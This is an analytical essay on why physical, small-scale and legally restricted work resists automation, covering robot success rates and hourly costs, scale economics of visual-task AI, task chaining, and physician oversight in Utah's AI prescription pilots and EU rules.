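The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or an intelligence test, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has refined how animals see, move and grasp. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and humans are not yet very good at it, so a machine can overtake them easily. People misjudge which skills are hard because they use the oldest ones without conscious effort.

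Some physical work was automated very early, despite the difficulty of machine perception. Threshing machines, which separate grain from straw, appeared in the 1780s, and robots were welding car bodies by the end of the 1960s. Neither machine had anything like a one-year-old's perception, because engineers had removed the need for it. A thresher beats the grain out of whatever passes through its drum, without having to find or grip individual stalks. A welding robot can repeat one fixed path because the production line holds every car body in the same position.

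The paradox is therefore about skills, and engineers can reduce the skills a task requires by rearranging the work. Some work is very hard to rearrange. An electrician rewiring an old house doesn't know what is behind the plaster until they cut into it, and then has to feed a cable past whatever is there. A carer dressing a frail patient has to guide a stiff arm into a sleeve that keeps changing shape, gently enough not to hurt the patient, who may lose their balance at any moment. Neither job takes much strength, and an industrial robot arm can position a part more precisely than either worker.

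The evolutionary argument has another weakness. Recognising faces, like using our hands, is an ancient and effortless skill, yet computers learned it from large collections of photographs. Nobody has recorded what hands feel and do on a comparable scale, and that shortage of data may explain as much of the remaining difficulty as evolution does.

### Variation, touch and precision

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, rated autonomous robots on 14 tasks. All three navigation tasks, which included delivering food and inspecting underwater cables, had reached commercial use or pilot service by February 2026. Of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, only one, picking varied items in a warehouse, had done so. Robots there succeed more than 99% of the time, but the warehouse is designed around them. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, works in a zone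 without people and calls for help with the rare item it can't manage.

Conditions on the seabed also vary, so variable surroundings can't be the only obstacle to automation. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can navigate despite small errors. It can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Variation therefore causes the most problems when a robot has to touch things.

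A robot's success rate at folding or lacing can drop when the objects vary, even though the action stays the same. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence reports a success rate of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to train a robot to lace shoes, and it succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task. On a messy version, it succeeded only 40% of the time, despite training on 3,000 demonstrations.

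Precision seems to be a smaller problem. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results for the model that DeepMind released in July 2026. With simple grippers, the model succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions and 74.2% of general picking and placing. Five-fingered hands are more versatile but so far much less reliable. With them, the model unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but it succeeded only 36% of the time at screwing one in, 44% at tying a trash bag and 32% at using a dustpan.

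### How much work is physical

*A Future That Works* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2017) estimated that physical work in predictable settings, such as assembly lines, accounted for 18% of American working hours and 13% of wages. Physical work in unpredictable settings, such as operating a crane on a building site or making hotel beds, accounted for 12% of hours and 9% of wages. McKinsey judged that the technology of the time could automate 81% of the hours in predictable settings but only 26% in unpredictable ones. The 81% and 26% figures are expert judgements about feasibility, and they turned out to be poor guides to adoption, since people still do much of the predictable work.

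Counting whole jobs gives a larger share. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023, about two-fifths of employees worked in transport, production, construction, repair, farming, cleaning, food service or care support, and they earned a little over a quarter of all pay. This count includes tasks in those jobs that aren't physical, such as filling in forms, but leaves out the physical work of dentists and surgeons.

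By either method, physical work is several times too large to be the last few percent. If machines did all the desk work and none of the physical work, at most 70% of hours would be automated, which would also limit the gain in output. Physical work in unpredictable settings comes closer, at 12% of hours. The tasks within it that combine variation, touch and a risk of injury might amount to a few percent, but nobody seems to have counted them.

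### Three tests of robots in 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a trial of it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Germany and Hungary. Humanoid robots made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while another AI model kept track of the job. The success rate was 96%, according to *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, a report in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor. Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people helped them.

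The 96% success rate could refer to single brackets or whole trays. If it refers to brackets and a tray holds ten, only about two-thirds of trays will be free of mistakes. If it refers to trays, the robots make far fewer mistakes. The trial also involved metal parts in a factory, the kind of setting where robots already did best. Still, it shows that a general model with humanlike hands can do factory work that would once have required a purpose-built machine.

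*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports DeepMind's laboratory results on more than 200 tasks, from tying a bow on a gift box to transferring liquids. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the task. If those are relative gains, a robot that used to succeed at a task 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

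The second test used general-purpose language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

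The failures were concentrated in a few tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Unlike the average scores on METR's software tasks and the MIT office tasks, these results show clearly which tasks are left over, and those tasks are ordinary housework.

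That list is partly a result of the test's design. Robots with specially trained controllers can load dishwashers, as Figure's humanoid has done with larger items. Anthropic found in earlier tests that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A simulation also leaves out worn motors, slippery plates that break, and people who get in the way.

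The best evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar homes comes from Physical Intelligence, which trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes and then had it tidy rooms in other homes. The robot put away loose items, moved clothes into laundry baskets and made beds. Rivière and Denain report that it performed almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, which suggests that a hundred homes may be enough to learn what homes have in common. A later model, π0.6, could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

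However, the robot often needed more than one try, and mistakes in tidying, such as putting a book in the wrong drawer, do little harm. Rivière and Denain found no tests with unfamiliar appliances, dried food residue or a dishwasher that was already nearly full. Success at tidying a bedroom is also weak evidence that a robot could rewire the room or dress a person.

### What a robot costs per hour

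A robot that can do a job still has to be cheaper than a person. Let *P* be its price, *L* its working life in years, *M* the yearly cost of maintenance and *H* the hours it works in a year. If one supervisor, who costs *W* an hour, looks after *N* robots, each hour of robot work costs

(*P* / *L* + *M*) / *H* + *W* / *N*.

A robot that works at a quarter of human speed needs four of those hours to do what a person does in one.

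Rivière and Denain give prices of $130,000 for Figure's humanoid and $20,000 for 1X's home robot, Neo. Humanoids are too new for their lifespan to be known, so the calculation below assumes five years, with annual maintenance at a tenth of the purchase price. It also assumes that workers and supervisors each cost $30 an hour, including benefits, and that each supervisor oversees ten robots. That ratio is plausible at the reliability reported from Mercedes-Benz. If a robot handles a part every 30 seconds and fails on 4% of them, it fails about five times an hour. If each failure takes a person a minute to fix, one person can oversee at most twelve robots.

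Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain, and the table uses a factor of four. The busy robot works 6,000 hours a year, or about 20 hours a day for 300 days. The other robot works 1,000 hours a year, as it might in a small workshop.

| Robot and use | Cost per robot hour | Cost of one human hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| $130,000, 6,000 hours a year | $9.50 | $38 |
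| $130,000, 1,000 hours a year | $42 | $168 |
| $20,000, 6,000 hours a year | $4 | $16 |
| $20,000, 1,000 hours a year | $9 | $36 |

At $30 an hour, a person is cheaper in every case except the inexpensive robot in constant use, and nobody has yet shown that a robot at that price can do factory work all day. The results also depend on how long the robot lasts and how fast it works. If the expensive robot lasted two years instead of five, its cost in the busy factory would rise from $38 to $64. If it instead worked at human speed, the cost would fall to $9.50, and the robot would pay for itself even on a single daily shift. Vulcan already works at close to human speed, which helps explain why warehouses use robots like it.

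Rivière and Denain argue that slowness matters less than it seems because robots can work 20 hours a day. That is true of a robot's output but only partly true of its cost. At a quarter of human speed, a robot working 6,000 hours a year does as much as a person does in 1,500 hours, about three-quarters of a full-time job. That work costs $57,000 a year with the expensive robot, including supervision, and $45,000 with a person.

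As robots get cheaper, supervision makes up a larger share of the cost. For the $20,000 robot in constant use, the supervisor accounts for $3 of the $4. If one person could supervise 43 robots, the number of cars per remote agent that Waymo reported in February, the cost of a human hour's work would fall from $16 to about $7. The price of physical automation therefore depends heavily on very high reliability, as it does in driving.

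Speed matters less in homes, because nobody pays the household for its own chores and a robot can work while everyone is out. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit. But the robot would have to do all of the cleaner's work without supervision. Loki Robotics, which has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months, says many unusual cases still needed a remote operator.

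### How quickly general models could change this

The case for fast progress rests on results from autumn 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. On the five benchmarks it has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits if the field appears active, but Artificial Analysis also found that language models can control robots capably.

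General models might help automate physical work because much of a physical task is understanding what to do. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. If general models do help, the advances that companies pay for in software would also improve robots at little extra cost. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares Google's RT-2, a 2023 model that generated robot movements directly, with GPT-3 in 2020. Language models took five years to get from GPT-3 to useful coding agents, so the same pace would bring comparably useful robots in about 2028.

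Predictions of slow progress in robotics also have a poor recent record. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, set a series of household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. Robots were meeting them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Meeting a challenge once doesn't show that a robot can do the chore reliably, though. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at these tasks about 52% of the time on average, with up to nine hours of training data for most tasks.

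The slower view starts from the difference between understanding a task and being able to do it physically. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that in RoboColiseum, a simulated test, language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four language models trailed a specialised model at handling objects. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Such a hint is easy to write for one pot, but the list for a whole house would be endless. Robots could learn from experience instead, but they have to collect it in real time, and simulations reproduce contact between objects less faithfully than movement through a room.

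Language models are also an expensive way to control a robot arm. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's index, the best model succeeds one time in ten, and each success takes 30 minutes and $115 in model use. That is $230 an hour, not including the robot. If progress continues at the pace since September for another year, Playground expects nine in ten to succeed, at three minutes and $12 each. The saving would come entirely from fewer failures, so the hourly cost would hardly change. Lowering it would require cheaper AI or smaller models that run on the robot itself.

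Even a perfect AI model would need robots to do physical work. Americans work roughly 270 billion hours a year, and McKinsey estimates that about 80 billion of those are physical. If each robot does 1,500 human hours' worth of work a year, as in the busy factory, doing all the physical work would take more than 50 million robots. The world installs about half a million industrial robots a year. At that rate, building enough would take a century, but if production doubled every year it would take seven years, or five if robots worked at human speed. Manufacturing can therefore delay adoption for years after the technical problem is solved, but that is no reason to expect the last robots to be harder to build than the first.

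Safety limits automation most in work such as dressing a patient. The previous version of the humanoid at Mercedes-Benz weighed 73 kilograms, enough to injure a frail person if it fell on them. To be 95% confident that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury in 100,000 hours, its maker needs about 300,000 hours of operation without one. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day could complete those hours in 15 days, but no hospital would allow that without a staff member beside each one. At $30 an hour, those staff would cost $9 million. A large company could afford this once, but it would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever new software changed how the robot moved.

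## Small markets, adaptation costs and linked tasks

Many tasks that machines could do are still done by people because there is too little of the work to cover the cost of adapting a machine to it. For example, a $9 million safety test adds $90 to the cost of each robot if its maker sells 100,000 of them, but $90,000 if it sells 100, even though the robot is equally capable in both cases.

### When automation pays

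Let *F* be the one-off cost of adapting a system to a task, *L* the number of years the system lasts, *M* the yearly cost of running and maintaining it, and *S* the wages it saves each year. Leaving interest aside, automation pays if

*F* / *L* + *M* < *S*.

The wages a system saves grow with the amount of work it does, but most of its costs don't, so it isn't worth having below a certain scale. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bakery that considers using a camera and computer vision to spot spoiled ingredients. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, which at a salary of $48,000 comes to $2,880 a year per baker.

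The researchers, most of them at MIT, estimated that the engineering for such a system would cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year for maintenance, or about $596,000 a year averaged over five years. They estimated that a bare-bones version, which assumes free data, free computing and a small engineering team, would cost about $156,000 a year.

| Bakers employed | Wages saved per year | Full system | Bare-bones system |
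|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $14,400 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| 100 | $288,000 | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| 1,000 | $2,880,000 | Pays | Pays |

The full system breaks even at 207 bakers and the minimal one at 54. Spoiled flour is no harder to recognise in a small bakery than in a large one, just as calls were no harder to connect in AT&T's small exchanges.

### The cost of automating 414 visual tasks

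Svanberg and colleagues searched O\*NET by hand and found 414 tasks in American businesses that are largely visual, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. People familiar with each job told them how accurate the work has to be. The researchers used this to estimate how many labelled images a system would need, then added the costs of computing, engineering and yearly retraining, which is needed because a system loses accuracy as the things in its images change. They compared the total with what firms of different sizes pay people for the same work.

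Automation was worth the cost for only 23% of the pay. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, contrasts this with the 80% of visual tasks that could technically be automated. The two percentages must have different bases, because the study also found that 88% of the pay, which is more than 80%, would be worth automating if one system served the whole country. A firm with 5,000 employees could justify automating less than a tenth of its visual work, and even a firm with more than a million could not justify automating the last 15%.

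Lower costs raise the share worth automating, but slowly. Using the bare-bones costs raises it from 23% to 49%. If the full cost halved every year from 2022, the share would reach half in 2026, a gain of about seven percentage points per halving. If costs fell by 10% a year, it would still be below half in 2042. Over this range, equal percentage cuts in cost bring roughly equal gains, as they would if tasks were spread evenly over a log scale. With yearly halving, people would still be cheaper for some visual work in 2042. But a $3 million system would then cost about $3, so the work left to people because they are cheaper would be worth almost nothing.

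Sharing a system among firms makes a much larger difference. In the newer estimates by Li and colleagues, the share of pay worth automating rises from 11% to 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry share one system, and to 99.6% if firms nationwide do. Some complex tasks in small professions would still not be worth automating at industry scale. Zoologists must tell apart more than 250 kinds of animals, and only 44% of their visual work would be worth automating, compared with 99% for airport security screeners.

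Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI and Scale* that differences in scale also explain about 63% of the variation between visual tasks in AI's advantage over people. They project that 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, will automate visual tasks by 2035.

But shared systems may spread slowly. A supplier has to win over thousands of firms, some of which won't want to release their images. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding tumours in ultrasound scans. Svanberg and colleagues calculate that if the scale of shared systems grew by 20% a year, they would automate a large share of visual work within a decade, while at 5% a year this would take decades.

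Their cost figures are rough. The researchers took the engineering costs for all 414 tasks from a single project, which forecast a time series rather than analysing images. About 40% of the tasks require more than 95% accuracy, and the cost estimates for these are the weakest because the researchers had no data in that range and had to extrapolate.

### What general-purpose models have changed

In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would replace specialised ones. They suspected that progress would slow, and pointed out that developers would never see most firms' images. One manufacturer, for example, wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no general model would have learned to recognise those parts.

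The slowdown has not come. A general model also no longer has to learn a firm's parts during training, because the manufacturer can give it an illustrated catalogue along with the customer's photograph. The language models in Artificial Analysis' robot test likewise relied on a little practice and their own notes. Li and colleagues and Lashkari and colleagues still base their costs on fine-tuning (further training) a vision model for each task, so they probably underestimate what a single firm could now automate profitably.

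Suppose the small bakery can set up a tablet with a general model for $5,000 and run it for $1,000 a year. Over five years that averages $2,000 a year, well below the $14,400 in wages. But someone has to photograph the ingredients, and saving each baker about half an hour a day is worth something only if the bakers have other work to do in that time.

Proving that a system is reliable still takes work when models improve. A bakery with 20 deliveries a week would need ten weeks to collect the 200 error-free cases needed to show a failure rate below 1.5%, and 19 years to collect the 20,000 needed to show a rate below 0.015%. A supplier with a thousand such customers could collect the 20,000 in a week, if the bakeries are similar enough for one bakery's results to apply to another.

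### Why AI takes over steps in groups

Whether a task is worth automating also depends on the tasks around it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as an ordered sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, in which case the person checks only the final output. If one attempt takes *t* minutes of the person's time and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the person repeats the chain until it works, which takes on average

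*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Suppose each step takes two minutes by hand, while instructing the AI and checking its output takes three, and the AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time. A person is faster at a single step. But five consecutive steps take ten minutes by hand and only 3.9 minutes on average if the AI does them all in a row, the person checks only the final output, and failed runs are repeated. If those five steps are scattered among others that the AI can't do, the person does all of them by hand. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. In lecturing, research, slides and examples form one block of preparation. In tutoring, similar activities alternate with questions to the student. AI can take over the lecturer's block more easily, even if both jobs contain the same number of suitable steps.

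Chaining can also make it faster to leave the AI a step it does badly. Suppose it succeeds at the third of the five steps only 70% of the time. On its own, that step would take 4.3 minutes with AI and two by hand. But doing it by hand splits the chain into two shorter ones, each with its own check, and the whole sequence takes 8.6 minutes. Leaving all five steps to the AI takes 5.3 minutes, including the extra attempts. Using the AI for the third step saves time once it succeeds there more than 43% of the time, even though a person would still be much faster at that step alone.

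Gains can therefore come in jumps, because a small improvement in AI can make a different arrangement of the work cheapest. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a two-step process costs 18 without AI. As AI quality rises to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost falls only to about 12.5, because AI helps with just the easier step. Beyond 0.77 the firm joins both steps in a chain, and the cost falls to 2 at perfect quality, so about two-thirds of the saving comes from the last quarter of the improvement in quality.

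The example generously assumes that the worker can recognise failures and that repeated attempts are independent. At a quality of 0.77, the chain works only about one time in six, so the worker has to spot the other five failures, including mistakes in a step that requires more skill than the worker has. Retrying also may not help, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined about 18,000 O\*NET tasks with records of Claude use and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, clearly longer than in randomly shuffled orders. Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, those where these tasks were more scattered used AI for fewer of them, though this result disappears under a stricter definition of "suited". When similar tasks appeared in several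 occupations, AI was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do the task if it also did an adjacent one, a sizeable effect given that AI did only about 13% of all tasks in the data. The researchers did not test whether gains come in jumps.

These patterns fit the model but don't confirm that people save time by skipping checks. The records don't show whether Claude's output passed from one task to the next without a person looking at it. Adjacent tasks may also be alike, for example when both consist of writing.

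### Removing a task instead of automating it

A firm can sometimes rearrange work so that nobody has to do a task that is hard to automate. Demirer and colleagues' main example is handing work over to a colleague, which can depend on social or tacit knowledge that AI can't easily supply. They assume that a worker's wage rises with the total skill the job requires. In one case, a less skilled worker does a long first step and a more skilled worker does a short second step. Labour costs 26, including 10 for the handover. One person could do both steps without a handover, but this would cost 36, because the firm would pay for both sets of skills even while that person did the easier step. If AI shortens the first step and reduces the skill needed for the second, one person can do both for 16, and the firm no longer needs the handover.

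Firms can also change the inputs to a task, as cotton growers did with their plants and Canada Post did with addresses. The small bakery could buy its flour from a wholesaler large enough to inspect it by machine. On a fixed list of tasks, inspection would then no longer be part of the bakery's human work, even though automating it there was never profitable.

It is hard to predict how often firms will do this. In the March 2026 lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor writes that economists know "almost nothing" so far about whether adopting AI requires organisational change, although history suggests it does.

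### Maintaining AI systems

An automated task can still need people if the system that does it needs upkeep. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that this need is permanent. Rules, products and customers change, and an AI system that nobody updates gradually becomes less useful. In their model, some workers maintain AI systems while the rest produce goods and services. In the long run the share of workers in maintenance is

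*s* = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(*r* + δ)).

Here δ is the fraction of AI capability lost each year, γ is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%, α is capital's share in production and *r* is the interest rate. The share *s* is above zero whenever δ is. About 6% of workers maintain AI systems when δ is 16.5%, γ is 0.05, α is 0.365 and *r* is 4%, the middle of the ranges Ansari and colleagues consider. They drew 200,000 random combinations from those ranges and got an average of 5.85%. The ranges for δ and γ are assumptions, not measurements. The value of γ matters most when capability decays quickly. With the other parameters at their middle values, *s* can't exceed 7.3% however fast the decay.

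The result depends on the assumption that only people can restore lost capability. If AI systems repair a fixed fraction of the loss, the same formula applies, with δ reduced to the part that people repair. If AI does 90% of the repairs, the share of workers in maintenance falls from 6% to 2.2%. If it does 99%, the share falls to 0.3%, and if it does all of them, the share falls to zero. Giving human maintainers better tools doesn't change their share in this model, because firms use the higher productivity to build up more capability.

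AI can probably take over much of this work. Ansari and colleagues distinguish between updates that break existing checks, new kinds of cases, and changes in what an organisation wants. Detecting a broken check or an unfamiliar case is similar to monitoring a training run, which OpenAI's agents usually do successfully already. Someone still has to decide on an organisation's new aims, but that may take much less labour than rebuilding the system's tests and examples.

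In the model, the other 94% of workers still produce goods and services, so the 6% is also not the human work that would remain in an otherwise automated economy. The authors may have a commercial interest in lasting demand for such work, because they refer to "our platform data" on online contracts and hourly rates.

### Rising wages

Higher wages make smaller uses worth automating. If pay doubles and a system costs the same, the system has to do only half as much work to pay for itself. When Svanberg and colleagues doubled the value of an AI system's work, the share of pay for visual tasks that was worth automating rose from 23% to 30%, about as much as when they halved the cost. But wages that grow by 2% a year take 35 years to double. At that rate and a constant system price, the five-baker bakery would wait about 190 years before the full system was worth buying. If the price also fell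 by 20% a year, the wait would be about 15 years.

Even this overstates the effect of wages as long as people adapt the systems. Much of the cost of a custom system is engineers' pay, and if that rises as fast as bakers' pay, the minimum scale hardly changes. Once AI does most of the adapting, higher wages increase the savings from automation but add little to its cost. A shortage of people for the remaining tasks would then raise their pay and make it worthwhile to automate ever smaller uses. An exception may be what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which people can keep doing without holding back growth.

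## Law, licences and liability

Rising wages can make it worth buying machines for ever smaller jobs, but not where the law forbids their use. A licence reserves a task for people with a particular qualification. A signature rule lets a machine do the work as long as a named person approves the result, and an oversight duty requires someone to be able to step in. Liability rules work less directly. A company that risks larger claims when no professional took part may keep a professional involved even where no statute requires it.

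### Reading the scan and signing the report

Radiology clearly shows the difference between doing a task and taking legal responsibility for it. Software can read a mammogram, but US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret it and sign the report. That physician must have read at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years. A patient can sue the physician who signed, and a licensing board can stop that physician from practising.

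Whether signing off on software's output is real work depends on how often the signer changes the result. A radiologist who studies each scan and corrects one report in 50 is preventing errors, but if she approves every report unchanged, her signature only establishes who is responsible. As software improves, a careful check can become a formality even if the law doesn't change.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that divided 80,000 women into two equal groups. In one group, software decided which scans needed only one reader. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in that group and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other. Most of the second readings were therefore unnecessary. But at least one radiologist still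 read every scan, so the trial can't show whether that reading was unnecessary too.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

When a doctor renews a prescription, signing it can be nearly the whole task. Licensing and telehealth laws are based on the assumption that only a licensed person can prescribe, according to *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office can do so only together with the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

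The first such pilot for prescriptions began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription records, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it is sent, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it is sent. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

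The agreement also provides for a "named prescriber", who never deals with the patient and may contribute nothing to a renewal except their name. The state promises not to discipline anyone for serving in this role.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that patients who keep refilling a prescription without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) also said that renewal often takes individual judgement, for example about overdue laboratory tests, and that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Doctronic, by contrast, argues in its proposal that clinicians currently often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions.

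The AI's questions cover most of what these critics worry about, so the objection applies at least as much to a doctor who renews a prescription without asking anything. A doctor might still notice something that a questionnaire misses, such as a patient's misunderstanding of their own condition. Comparing the AI's decisions with physicians' is one way to find out how often that happens.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials reasoned that it was already safe because a physician was reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That review is a good reason to continue the first stage, but it is not evidence that the later stages are safe. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.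 Doctronic rated none of its AI's reported disagreements with clinicians as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In another Utah pilot, with Legion Health, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That is enough requests to expose a common fault but not to rule out a rare one. Even if none of the 1,250 requests led to a serious injury, that would show only that the injury rate is probably below about one in 400.

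### How much physician time is left

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. It chooses from preapproved treatments based on facial images and answers to set questions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

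The table shows the estimated physician time per patient, assuming that an ordinary visit lasts ten minutes, a review lasts two minutes, the AI refers one patient in 20 for an ordinary visit, and the weekly sample covers 10% of patients, the top of Doctronic's range.

| Stage | Physician's role | Review time per patient | Total, including referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | Sees every patient | None | 10 minutes |
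| Patients 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription beforehand | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Patients 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| After patient 500 | Reviews a weekly sample | 12 seconds | 42 seconds |

Physician time doesn't fall between the first stage and the second. Patients get their prescriptions sooner, but the physician can no longer prevent a bad one, only correct it. Sampling brings the large saving, 72%. By then 30 of the 42 seconds go to referred patients, so reducing the sample further would save little.

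A rule that requires a signature on every prescription would therefore limit how much care each doctor can provide. A physician who works 2,000 hours a year could treat 12,000 acne patients in the ordinary way, supervise 48,000 by reviewing every prescription, or supervise about 171,000 by reviewing only a sample. The prices also make sense only with sampling. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a two-minute review would cost $5 at an assumed $150 an hour.

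Sampling is a weak check on rare mistakes. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and makes a serious mistake with one in 1,000. A physician who reviews 20 of the 200 each week would come across such a mistake about once in 50 weeks. In that time, about ten patients would have received a harmful prescription. Complaints from pharmacists and patients would probably reveal the problem first.

Both pilots depend on temporary permission. Nolla's lasts a year, and Doctronic can ask for only one extension of up to a year. States also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether its AI is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme, according to the Associated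 Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That doesn't settle the question, so a company deciding whether to expand to 50 states has to plan for the possibility that the FDA will intervene later.

### Oversight duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a broader rule for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses credit or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

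Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so one employee could oversee thousands. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

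Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. For a decision to count as human, regulators' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't escape the rule by having an employee sign whatever the score implies, and has to pay for the time a real review takes.

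### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work alongside automated systems can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and its maker. The title compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

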